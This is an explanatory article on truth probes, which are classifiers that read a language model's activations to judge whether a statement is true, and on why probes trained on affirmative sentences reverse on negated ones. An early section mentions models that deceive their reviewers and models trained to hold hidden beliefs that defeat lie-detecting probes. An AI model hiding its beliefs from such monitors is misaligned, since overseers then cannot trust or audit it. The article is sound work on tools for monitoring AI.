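# Why truth probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated statements

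## What is a truth probe, and how is it trained?

A truth probe is a small classifier that predicts from a language model's internal activations whether the statement the model has just processed is true. A probe may label "The earth orbits the sun" correctly but get "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" wrong, though both depend on the same fact. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that probes trained on sentences without "not" often did worse than chance on sentences with it. This is odd because even a classifier with no information should be right about 50% of the time.

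### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model breaks text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The model then processes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list for every token from the previous layer's lists for that token and the tokens before it. An activation is the list, or vector, for one token at one layer. OPT-6.7b, a 2022 model from Facebook, has 32 layers, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for each possible next token.

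In these models, the activation over a word can depend only on that word and the words before it. In "The earth orbits the sun", the activation over the first "The" can't contain information about "orbits", but the activation over "sun" can draw on the whole sentence. So if the model computes whether the sentence is true, it makes sense to look for the result at the end.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested which activations in Meta's LLaMA-2-13B affect whether it labels a statement true or false. They gave the model a prompt ending "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and recorded how strongly it favoured TRUE over FALSE as the next word. They then reran the prompt many times, each time replacing one activation with its counterpart from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true. Three groups of activations affected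 the answer: those over the city's name, those over the statement's last word and full stop, and those at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to reply. Truth probes read the activations over the last word or the full stop, and Levinstein and Herrmann found little difference between these two positions.

### Why researchers do not simply ask the model

Training does not always reward a language model for telling the truth. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model trained to imitate human text may repeat human misconceptions, and that a model trained to win human approval may make errors its reviewers can't catch. Asking the model what it believes doesn't solve this problem, because the same process produces the reply, and its output might not depend on any internal record of what is true.

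*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) argues that a model needs an internal record of whether a statement is true in order to predict text well. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a likely continuation is that people used to think so, while after "The Earth orbits the sun", a likely continuation is something about the other planets. A model that predicts both well has to represent the difference somewhere, and it may do so even when its own output is false. This argument is a reason to look for such a record, but it doesn't show that the record is general enough to cover every kind of sentence.

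A reliable probe would help people audit models, monitor them in use and work out afterwards what went wrong, but none exists yet. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested several lie detectors on 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Activation probes did better on more capable models when a prompt induced the lying, but their performance dropped sharply on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs.

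### SAPLMA: learning from labelled statements

Azaria and Mitchell called their probe SAPLMA, for "Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations". They first assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five topics, they filled in sentences from tables. The true statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" uses values from a single row, while the false statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34" takes its number from another row. For scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and their opposites, then dropped 48 that at least one of two human checkers had questioned.

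They ran each statement through OPT-6.7b and saved the activation at the end of the statement, trying five layers. The probe receives only the activation's 4,096 numbers, not the words. It is a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below and replaces a negative result with zero. A final unit applies the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), to give an output between 0 and 1, and an output above 0.5 counts as "true". Training makes five passes through the labelled data and adjusts the probe's weights to move its output towards 1 for true statements and towards 0 for false ones. The language model's weights stay fixed.

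Azaria and Mitchell trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, rotating which topic was held out. A probe trained and tested only on cities might succeed by picking up some quirk of sentences about cities. If a probe trained on topics such as cities and animals also works on chemical elements, it must be using something the topics have in common, which they hoped was truth.

With OPT-6.7b, the probe averaged 71% accuracy at the best layer, ranging from 61% on animals to 81% on cities and companies. With LLaMA2-7b, the average was 83%. When Azaria and Mitchell instead showed OPT-6.7b a few labelled examples and asked it directly whether statements were true, it averaged about 54%. The probe was not just memorizing, because when they randomly shuffled the true and false labels, it could fit only 62.5% of its training data, compared with 86.4% with the real labels. These models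 are small by today's standards, but the results showed that the activations carry something that correlates with truth across topics.

The training sentences were also grammatically similar across topics, since nearly all were affirmative. *Truth is Universal*, a later study of the negation problem, uses "Berlin is the capital of Germany" as its example of an affirmative statement and "Berlin is not the capital of Germany" as its negated counterpart. A statement's polarity is whether it is affirmative or negated. Polarity and truth vary independently. For example, "The sun doesn't orbit the earth" is negated and true, while "The sun orbits the earth" is affirmative and false.

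Azaria and Mitchell published SAPLMA's scores for a few extra sentences, two of them negated. "Humans don't need water" scored 0.03 and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress" scored 0.08. Both sentences are false, so the low scores are correct. But a probe that gave a low score to every negated sentence would also have got them right, and the list has no true negated sentence to test for this.

### Linear probes and directions

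SAPLMA's hidden layers let it draw complicated boundaries between true and false. A linear probe has none. It multiplies each number in the activation *a* by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant *b*, and applies the sigmoid:

p = σ(θ·a + b)

The weights θ have as many entries as the activation, so θ can be pictured as an arrow in the same space. This arrow is the probe's direction, and the score depends only on how far the activation lies along it. For example, in two dimensions with θ = (2, −1) and b = 0, the activation (0.8, 0.3) gives 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.3. Since σ(1.3) is about 0.79, the probe outputs "true". Adding (1, 2) to the activation doesn't change the score, because (1, 2) is at right angles to θ and contributes 2 − 2 = 0.

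There are several ways to choose θ from labeled statements. Logistic regression adjusts it step by step to fit the labels. Marks and Tegmark's simplest probe sets θ to the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones. If a linear probe works well, the information must be laid out in the activations in a very simple way, which is why the success of linear probes led to talk of a "truth direction" inside the model. The sign of θ also matters, because replacing θ and b with −θ and −b turns every output p into 1 − p, which reverses the probe's classification of every statement.

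### CCS: learning without labels

Relying on labels is a weakness if the aim is to find out things people don't already know. Burns and colleagues devised Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which chooses θ without labels. It uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false.

1. Write many contrast pairs. Each consists of a statement x+, such as "The earth is flat", and its negation x−, "The earth is not flat". (Burns and colleagues mostly used questions followed by opposite answers, such as "Yes" and "No"; plain sentence pairs are Levinstein and Herrmann's version.)
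2. Run both members of each pair through the language model and save the activation of the last token.
3. Normalize: subtract the average activation of all the x+ statements from each x+ activation, and do the same separately for the x− statements.
4. Train a probe p to make the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs, as small as possible.
5. To classify x+, average p(x+) and 1 − p(x−), and see which side of 0.5 the result falls on.

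The consistency loss is (1 − p(x+) − p(x−))², which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence loss is min(p(x+), p(x−))², which is zero when either probability is zero. Suppose a probe partway through training gives a probability of 0.2 to "The earth is flat" and 0.7 to "The earth is not flat". The consistency loss is (1 − 0.2 − 0.7)² = 0.01, the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total is 0.05.

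| Output of the probe | p(x+) | p(x−) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly trained, as above | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 for everything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 for everything | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct and certain | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 if the sentence lacks "not", 0 if it has it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows show why two losses are needed, since each one alone can be minimized by a trivial probe that the other penalizes. Using both still doesn't rule out the probe in the last row, which only detects the word "not". It gives the two statements in every pair opposite, fully confident scores, so its loss is zero on the whole dataset. If half of the affirmative statements are true, its accuracy is 50%. The loss doesn't depend on which statements are true, so it can't distinguish this probe from a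 perfect one.

Step 3 was meant to stop the probe from sorting sentences by negation. Once the averages are subtracted, θ·a averages zero over the x+ statements and over the x− statements, whatever θ is. A linear probe then can't put every affirmative sentence above the threshold and every negated one below it, because both groups have the same average score before the sigmoid. But this guarantee covers only the averages, and it doesn't apply to a probe with a hidden layer. Levinstein and Herrmann found that their reported CCS probes, which had a hidden layer, still sorted sentences by negation. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds that removing the most prominent difference between the two halves of a pair helps only if the next most prominent one is knowledge, which it may not be.

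Burns and colleagues tested CCS on their own question-and-answer data. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, it reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a logistic regression trained with labels. They also put a string of absurd wrong answers in front of each question for UnifiedQA, a question-answering model. The accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Probes are attractive because they can remain accurate in cases like this, where the model's own answers get worse.

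### Reading the scores

Accuracy is the share of statements that a probe classifies correctly. On a test set that is half true and half false, guessing gives 50%. Accuracy depends on the threshold, so a probe can score every true statement above every false one and still do no better than guessing. For example, if every true statement scores 0.3 and every false one scores 0.1, then with a threshold of 0.5 the probe classifies them all as false, and its accuracy is 50%.

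AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids this because it doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. If two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in three of the four true–false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 0 means every false statement scores above every true one.

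Comparing accuracy with AUROC helps distinguish two ways a probe can fail on negated statements. If adding "not" only lowered all the scores, accuracy would fall towards 50% while AUROC stayed high, and moving the threshold would fix the probe. If "not" reverses the order of the scores, AUROC falls towards 0. The probe's scores still carry the information, and someone who knew about the reversal could flip its verdicts and turn 20% accuracy into 80%. Flipping would not help at an AUROC of 0.5, because the scores rank true statements above false ones only half the time. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports a nearly complete reversal in some early layers of the model, where probes that ranked simple affirmative statements almost perfectly had an AUROC of about 0 on the negated versions.

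A probe that guesses on 100 statements will score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so a score of 46% is consistent with guessing, while 20% is strong evidence that the probe is systematically wrong. Combining affirmative and negated statements in one score can also hide a reversal, because a probe that is always right on affirmative statements and always wrong on negated ones scores 50% on an even mixture, which looks like guessing. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) avoids this problem by training on affirmative statements and testing on negated ones topic by topic, but it counts any AUROC above 0.5 as successful generalization, which is a lenient threshold.

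The CCS loss stays the same when p(x+) and p(x−) are swapped, so it doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues score each probe under both readings and keep the higher accuracy. A CCS probe therefore can't fall below 50% on the set it is scored on, and a probe that got every statement in that set backwards would appear perfectly accurate.

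## What happened when Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes on negated sentences?

Levinstein and Herrmann ran two experiments, one on SAPLMA-style probes trained with labels and one on CCS. Both kinds of probe did badly, but for different reasons. Later papers often merge the two results.

### Probes trained with labels

Levinstein and Herrmann first rebuilt SAPLMA on a larger model, Meta's LLaMA 30b, which has 33 billion parameters and 60 layers. They read activations over the penultimate token (the last word before the full stop) at layers 52, 56 and 60, because they thought a model was more likely to compute whether a sentence is true after processing its grammar and word meaning. To Azaria and Mitchell's six topics they added 10,000 statements about capitals, a set that overlaps heavily with the one about cities. For each dataset and layer, they trained ten probes and kept the most accurate.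 On affirmative statements about a topic left out of training, accuracy ranged from 69% for elements to 97% for capitals, where the overlap with cities helped.

They then made two new test sets by negating existing statements. NegFacts contains negations of some of the scientific facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". NegCompanies contains 550 negated statements about companies. About half the statements in each set are true.

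They tested probes on each negated set after two kinds of training. "Affirmative training" used only affirmative statements and excluded the test topic, so a probe tested on NegFacts was trained on no scientific facts, affirmative or negated. "Mixed training" used all seven affirmative datasets, including the affirmative versions of the test statements, plus the negated set on the other topic.

| Test set and training | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
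|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| NegFacts, affirmative training | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| NegFacts, mixed training | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| NegCompanies, affirmative training | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
| NegCompanies, mixed training | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

When the probes are trained on affirmative statements, five of their six scores on negated statements are below 50%. The exception is 55.5% on NegCompanies in the last layer.

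On a test set that is half true, random guessing would score about 50%. A score of 37.3% means that the probe calls false statements "true" about 25 percentage points more often than true ones. On the original Facts in layer 56, it called true statements "true" 64 points more often than false ones.

But the reversal is only partial, because flipping every verdict would give 62.7% accuracy, well short of 82%. A probe would also score about 37% if it kept its 82% accuracy on 30% of the negated statements and was wrong 82% of the time on the other 70%. Levinstein and Herrmann report accuracy on these sets but not AUROC, so we can't tell from their figures whether the reversal is weak everywhere or strong on most of the statements.

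The evidence from NegCompanies is weaker. With 550 statements, a probe that guesses scores within about four points of 50% in 95% of cases, so 46.0% is consistent with guessing, while 43.1% is not. The 55.5% looks like a small success, though selection may have inflated it. If Levinstein and Herrmann chose the best of ten probes by accuracy on the negated set, every figure in the table is the highest of ten. In that case, 55.5% is weaker evidence that the probes succeed, and 37.3% is stronger evidence that they fail.

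Mixed training raised every score above 50%, but none above 63%. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the original probes had probably learned some feature that tracks truth in the training data but not in even slightly different sentences. The low scores after affirmative training support this well. Mixed training is a weaker test because, if they used the datasets whole, the 550 negated company statements were only about 3% of the training data. It also exposed the probes to the affirmative originals of the test statements, which could have hurt, and to negated statements on another topic, which could have helped. For example, a probe that had learned to output "true" for anything about the earth orbiting the sun would get the negation wrong. The scores show only the net effect, and Levinstein and Herrmann expected that more negated examples would produce better probes.

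They also tested only one language model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* disputes their conclusion for this reason, and hypothesizes that whether probing works on negated sentences depends more on the language model than on the probe.

### CCS failed on data like its own training data

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) summarizes both experiments as showing that the probes "do not generalize to negated variants of the data", even with negated data in training. Levinstein and Herrmann's own abstract also describes both methods as failing to generalize, but this description is misleading for CCS. CCS trains on contrast pairs, so half of its training sentences were negated, and they came from the same datasets as the test sentences. The CCS probes failed to find truth at all, rather than finding it in affirmative sentences and failing to generalize to negated ones.

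Levinstein and Herrmann built the pairs by matching Facts with NegFacts and Companies with NegCompanies. In the original CCS study, GPT-J had the lowest average accuracy of the six models, 61.7%. This was already a warning sign, because GPT-J was the only one that reads text strictly from left to right, as LLaMA does.

Levinstein and Herrmann tried a variety of methods and settings. The probes consistently reached a low loss, but their accuracy was between 50%, the lowest score possible for a CCS probe, and 57%. They give detailed results for probes with one hidden layer of 100 units:

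| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average output, affirmative | Average output, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |

A probe that tracked truth would average about 0.5 on both kinds of sentence, since about half of each kind are true. The probes in layers 56 and 60 instead detected the word "not", giving nearly every affirmative sentence a score close to 1 and nearly every negated one a score close to 0. Their accuracy of 55% to 57% needn't reflect any sensitivity to truth, because a probe that classifies every affirmative sentence as true is right about those sentences as often as they are true.

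The probe in layer 52, by contrast, had too low a loss for many of its outputs to be near 0.5. Its average of 0.389 therefore means that it scored roughly four in ten affirmative sentences near 1 and the rest near 0. It divided the pairs in a way that had nothing to do with truth.

### Why normalization did not hide the negation

Normalization was supposed to prevent this. Levinstein and Herrmann followed the procedure Burns and colleagues described, and also divided by each group's standard deviations, as Burns and colleagues had done in practice. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on deleting chosen information from activations, proves that equal averages block linear predictors under any convex loss, meaning one for which the loss at an average of several scores is never more than the average of their losses.

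1. Take any linear score meant to predict which group an activation belongs to. Its average over a group equals its value at the group's average activation.
2. Because the loss is convex, replacing every score in a group with the group's average score can't increase the loss.
3. If both groups have the same average activation, this replacement gives every activation the same score. So no linear score can beat a constant.

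Step 1 fails for a probe with a hidden layer. Suppose affirmative sentences have activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), equally often, while negated ones have (1, −1) and (−1, 1), also equally often. In both groups, each number already has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so normalizing changes nothing. No straight line separates the groups, but two hidden units that compute max(0, a₁ + a₂) and max(0, −a₁ − a₂) can, because their sum is 2 for every affirmative sentence and 0 for every negated one. He, Li and colleagues (2026) also note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a study of medical-image data, that small neural networks may still recover the group when the averages are equal.

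We can only infer that something like this happened in LLaMA 30b. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that their probes could still detect negation after normalization, but not which pattern in the activations the probes used to detect it.

In their preprint, Levinstein and Herrmann describe normalization as ineffective. In the journal version, they limit this claim to probes with hidden layers and credit Daniel Filan with pointing out that linear probes could not separate the two groups after normalization. The linear probes still found directions that had low loss but did not correlate with truth. Blocking the shortcut through "not" therefore did not make CCS find truth, because other shortcuts remained.

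### Would passing the negation test be enough?

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that neither training method can be relied on to isolate truth, even if someone fixes the problem with negation.

For probes trained with labels, the difficulty is choosing the sentences. Researchers need statements that the model is in a position to know and that they can label without dispute. This excludes "France is hexagonal" and most claims about what a higher minimum wage would do. In the remaining sentences, truth coincides with many other properties, such as "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" or "accepted by the scientific community". A probe for any of these would have done well on the original datasets. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to an image classifier trained on pictures that show cows only on grass and camels only on sand, which may label a cow on sand as a camel.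 Imperfect labels add to the problem. The facts dataset includes the sentence that humans have five senses, which many people believe but which isn't clearly true. Where labels follow popular belief instead of truth, a probe for popular belief will fit them better than a probe for truth.

Some of these alternatives are much easier to rule out than others. Negated sentences are easy to label, so a training set with enough of them excludes "true and contains no negation". "Commonly believed" is harder to rule out, because people rely heavily on common beliefs when they label sentences, and a probe would be most useful on questions that nobody can label. Marks and Tegmark concede that their own simple statements can't separate truth from common belief. The negation experiment is evidence of the easier problem, but it doesn't show that probes track common belief instead of truth.

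The property "true and contains no negation" doesn't explain the numbers either. A probe that detected it would classify every statement in NegFacts as false and score about 50%. A probe that scores 37.3% must respond to something more common in false negated sentences than in true ones.

The argument against CCS is that consistency is too weak a requirement. Let P be any property of a sentence x, such as being commonly believed. "x is true and has P" is the exact opposite of "x is false or lacks P", so their probabilities add up to 1 whatever P is:

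Pr(x ∧ P) + Pr(¬x ∨ ¬P) = 1

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". A probe that outputs the first probability for the affirmative sentence and the second for its negation has a consistency loss of zero. Enforcing all the laws of probability would eliminate some choices of P, but far from all of them. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove more generally that, for any way of sorting questions into two groups, some probe sorts them that way and has the lowest possible CCS loss. Their theorem doesn't show that training will find such a probe.

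The identity is less damaging than it first appears, because it requires the probe to use a different rule for each sentence in the pair. If a probe output the probability of "true and commonly believed" for both sentences, the total could be well under 1. For an obscure fact, neither the statement nor its negation is commonly believed, so both outputs would be near 0. To get a total of 1, the probe has to detect which sentence is negated and switch rules. Normalization makes that difficult for a linear probe, but the outputs in layers 56 and 60 show that probes with a hidden layer could do it. Some properties don't require the switch. For example, on a question where almost everyone has an opinion, "most people believe this" will usually hold for exactly one of the two sentences, as truth does.

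Levinstein and Herrmann also worry that even an accurate probe might not show that a language model represents truth. They imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they aren't his beliefs, and he keeps trading on his own bad predictions. Similarly, a probe might extract truth from information that the model never uses as a record of truth. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, they propose that a pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, is used by the model, and can misrepresent the property. Flipping the outputs of a probe with 37% accuracy could raise its accuracy to 63%, but this would satisfy only the first condition.

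### Were the datasets to blame?

Marks and Tegmark call the statements used by Azaria and Mitchell and by Levinstein and Herrmann "confusing", and built simpler datasets for their own work. The originals include "The giant anteater uses walking for locomotion" and "Lowe's engages in the provision of telecommunication services". If LLaMA 30b couldn't interpret some statements, or lacked the relevant facts, that would help explain why accuracy on affirmative company statements was only 72% to 77%. Either problem would also pull scores on negated statements towards 50%, which could have hidden part of the reversal on NegCompanies.

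Confusing data may have contributed to the CCS failure too. On Marks and Tegmark's cleaner pairs, CCS probes for the two larger LLaMA-2 models generalized about as well as probes trained with labels. But those experiments also used different language models and earlier layers, so they don't show that the cleaner pairs caused the better results.

The complaint can't explain scores well below 50%, because statements that are too confusing to judge should lead to guesses, not systematic errors. Bad labels don't explain these scores either, since about 70% of the labels in NegFacts would have to be wrong for a probe that was really 82% accurate on negated statements to score 37.3%. Marks and Tegmark also found a reversal in their own clean data. In early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separates true from false statements about the locations of cities is reversed when the statements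 contain "not".

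## Why does "not" reverse a probe's verdict?

Marks and Tegmark suggest that the reversed direction in LLaMA-2-13B represents something simpler than truth, such as "close association", which is whether the two names in a sentence belong together. In affirmative sentences about where cities are, close association correlates with truth. "Paris is in France" has it and is true, while "Paris is in Japan" lacks it and is false. Adding "not" changes both truth values but leaves the association between the names the same. A probe that detects close association will therefore classify "Paris is not in France" as true and "Paris is not in Japan" as false.

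A probe's verdict can also reverse without the word "not". Marks and Tegmark compared statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than fifty-four" with statements that use "smaller" instead. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction separating true from false statements in one set was opposite to that in the other. A feature such as "the first number is bigger" would produce this pattern, because it correlates with truth in the "larger" statements and with falsehood in the "smaller" ones.

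### Is the probe detecting probable text?

One feature of this kind is easy to measure. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, and Marks and Tegmark calculated how the log of that probability correlates with truth in LLaMA-2-70B:

| Topic | Affirmative statements | Negated statements |
|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 0.85 | −0.63 |
| Spanish–English translations | 0.95 | −0.89 |

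The negative correlations arise because the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in", even though "France" makes the sentence false. A probe that learned from affirmative statements to detect probable text would therefore get most negated statements wrong.

Marks and Tegmark tested whether truth probes detect only how probable a text is. They trained probes on 10,000 pieces of non-factual text, each ending in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely one. These probes were accurate on affirmative translations but did worse than chance on datasets in which probable statements tend to be false. Truth probes that detected only probability would also do worse than chance on those datasets. But in later layers of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements about cities separate in the same direction whether or not they contain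 "not". Marks and Tegmark conclude that the models also represent information about truth beyond the text's plausibility.

Marks and Tegmark's intervention experiments complicate this a little. They added probe directions to LLaMA-2-13B's activations for false translations and measured how far its answer moved towards TRUE. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model became as confident as it is about true statements. The difference-of-means direction from cities and negated cities scored 0.85, but the one from probable and improbable text scored 0.70, and they couldn't explain why this second direction worked so well. They ran the test on affirmative translations, where probability and truth almost coincide, so it is a poor test for telling them apart.

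### A model with two directions

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler propose that activations contain both a general truth direction, t_G, and a polarity-sensitive truth direction, t_P:

activation ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, while p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector μ is the average activation for statements with the same topic and polarity. Every true statement gets +t_G and every false one gets −t_G. The sign of t_P depends on polarity as well:

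| Statement | τ | p | τ·p | Activation minus μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 | t_G + t_P |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −1 | −t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 | −t_G + t_P |

The product τ·p is an exclusive-or of truth and negation, equal to +1 when a statement is true or negated but not both. In the table, it is +1 for exactly the two statements that pair Paris with France, because those are the statements that would be true with any "not" deleted. On these sentences, that is the same as close association, so t_P is the direction we would expect if Marks and Tegmark are right.

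Suppose a model has represented close association (c) and polarity (p), each as +1 or −1, and a linear probe computes αc + βp. The true statements in the table have (c, p) = (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), and the false ones have (−1, +1) and (+1, −1). Both groups have an average score of zero, so no choice of α and β separates them. The model has to combine association with polarity and store the result along a new direction before a linear probe can read off truth for both affirmative and negated statements.

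"Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false even though the two names are closely associated. Marks and Tegmark made their false statements by drawing countries at random, in proportion to how often each appeared in the true ones. Few of these statements pair names as closely associated as Sydney and Australia, so we can't use the city data to determine whether t_P represents close association or "true without the 'not'".

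Bürger and colleagues found the two-direction pattern in several models, including LLaMA3-8B (base and instruction-tuned), LLaMA2-13B-chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. The equation describes where the activations lie, but doesn't show that the model uses t_G as a single feature. When a reader raised this, Bürger agreed that t_G might be a combination of other features. He pointed out that t_G still worked on new topics, new types of statement and sentences ending in "!" instead of a full stop, which makes a fragile combination less likely.

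### When does an affirmative probe reverse?

The equation predicts what a difference-of-means probe will do if its training data contains only affirmative statements.

1. The average true affirmative activation is μ + t_G + t_P, and the average false one is μ − t_G − t_P. Their difference is 2(t_G + t_P), so the probe's direction is θ = t_G + t_P.
2. Let μ′ be the average activation for negated statements. A true negated statement is at μ′ + t_G − t_P and a false one is at μ′ − t_G + t_P.
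3. The probe gives the true negated statement a score of θ·μ′ + (t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P). The second term is the truth signal, and it equals |t_G|² − |t_P|².
4. For the false negated statement, the truth signal has the opposite sign.

The probe ranks true negated statements above false ones if t_G is longer than t_P, and below them if t_P is longer. For affirmative statements, the truth signal is |t_G + t_P|², which can't be negative, so we can't tell from high accuracy on these statements whether t_G or t_P is longer.

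With perpendicular directions, the numbers work out as follows:

| Length of t_G | Length of t_P | Signal, affirmative | Signal, negated | Result on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | −3 | Reversal |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Chance |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | Transfer |

In the first row, we can write t_G as (1, 0) and t_P as (0, 2), so θ = (1, 2). If we leave out μ′, a true negated statement lies at (1, −2) and scores 1 − 4 = −3, while a false one lies at (−1, 2) and scores +3. Real activations scatter around these points, so AUROC usually won't be exactly 0, 0.5 or 1.

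*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports a clear case of reversal at layer 14, halfway through the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The difference-of-means directions for affirmative and negated statements had a cosine of −0.415. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite.) The affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. Adding the two directions cancels t_P and leaves t_G, which had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated statements. If the two directions are equally long, a cosine of −0.415 implies that t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G.

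Vicidomini also pooled affirmative and negated pairs, without labelling their polarity, and looked for the direction along which the true and false members of a pair differed most. At layer 15, this direction was nearly the same as t_P (cosine 0.959). The equation predicts this whenever t_P is clearly the longer of the two vectors.

A probe trained by logistic regression can avoid this reversal on the same activations. Marks and Tegmark prove that, with unlimited data and normally distributed scatter that is the same for true and false statements, logistic regression gives less weight to directions with more scatter. If the scatter along t_G and t_P is independent, with standard deviations s_G and s_P, the signal on negated statements becomes |t_G|²/s_G² − |t_P|²/s_P². With lengths 1 and 2 again, s_G = 1 and s_P = 3, the signal is 1 − 4/9, or about 0.56. Because the signal is positive, this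 probe transfers to negated statements, unlike the difference-of-means probe.

### A shift is different from a reversal

The word "not" also changes the average activation from μ to μ′. This shift adds the same amount to a linear probe's score for every negated statement, which can lower accuracy but leaves AUROC unchanged.

A shift in scores can also hide a reversal. With lengths 1 and 2, true negated statements score −3 and false ones +3. Adding 4 to every score gives 1 and 7, so with a threshold of zero the probe calls everything true. Its accuracy is 50%, although its AUROC is 0. Accuracy on Levinstein and Herrmann's negated company statements was close to 50%, so without AUROC we can't rule out a strong reversal there.

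Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, makes the same distinction using signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists use to study judgements.

### How the reversal changes from layer to layer

If a model first computes which names belong together and only later combines the result with "not", t_P should dominate in early layers and t_G in later ones. The accuracy of an affirmative probe on negated statements should then rise across layers from below chance to above it.

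Marks and Tegmark saw this sequence in LLaMA-2-13B. They plotted activations for statements about cities and their negations along the two directions in which the activations varied most. In early layers, the direction from false to true for negated statements was opposite to the one for affirmative statements. These false-to-true directions were roughly perpendicular around layer 12 and aligned in later layers. Marks and Tegmark interpret this as the model first representing something like close association and then a more abstract concept that tracks truth in both sets. The evidence is visual, and a plot of the two directions of greatest variation can miss a weaker truth signal that a probe could use.

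*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* provides the missing measurements. In this study, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained a linear probe on affirmative city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, and tested it on the negated versions. The probe was nearly perfect on affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated ones, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, but it transferred well in the middle layers. They also calculated how much of the truth-related variance in the activations lies along each direction:

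| Layer | Share along t_P | Share along t_G |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.10 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |

The share of the variance explained by t_P is shrinking, and by layer 16 it is smaller than t_G's. If these shares are proportional to the squared lengths of the directions, t_P is about twice as long as t_G at layer 7, and the two are equally long at layer 12. The equation then predicts reversal at layer 7 and chance accuracy at layer 12, which fits the measured change from reversal to transfer. The shares add up to only about half of the truth-related variance at layer 7 and two thirds at layer 12, so two directions may not capture all of it.

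Layer 12 is also the layer that Bürger and colleagues analysed. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. This limits the claim in *Truth is Universal* without contradicting its measurements, since a pattern can appear in many models but only in some of their layers. Vicidomini found a strong reversal halfway through Qwen2.5-1.5B, which suggests that the transition doesn't happen at the same relative depth in every model.

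The claim by Poulis and colleagues that early probes "primarily capture sentence polarity" also can't be literally right. The probe's training statements are all affirmative, so polarity can't help to separate true from false. A probe that detected only polarity would have an AUROC of 0.5 on both test sets. An AUROC near 1 on affirmative statements and near 0 on negated ones means that the probe detects something that "not" leaves unchanged, such as close association.

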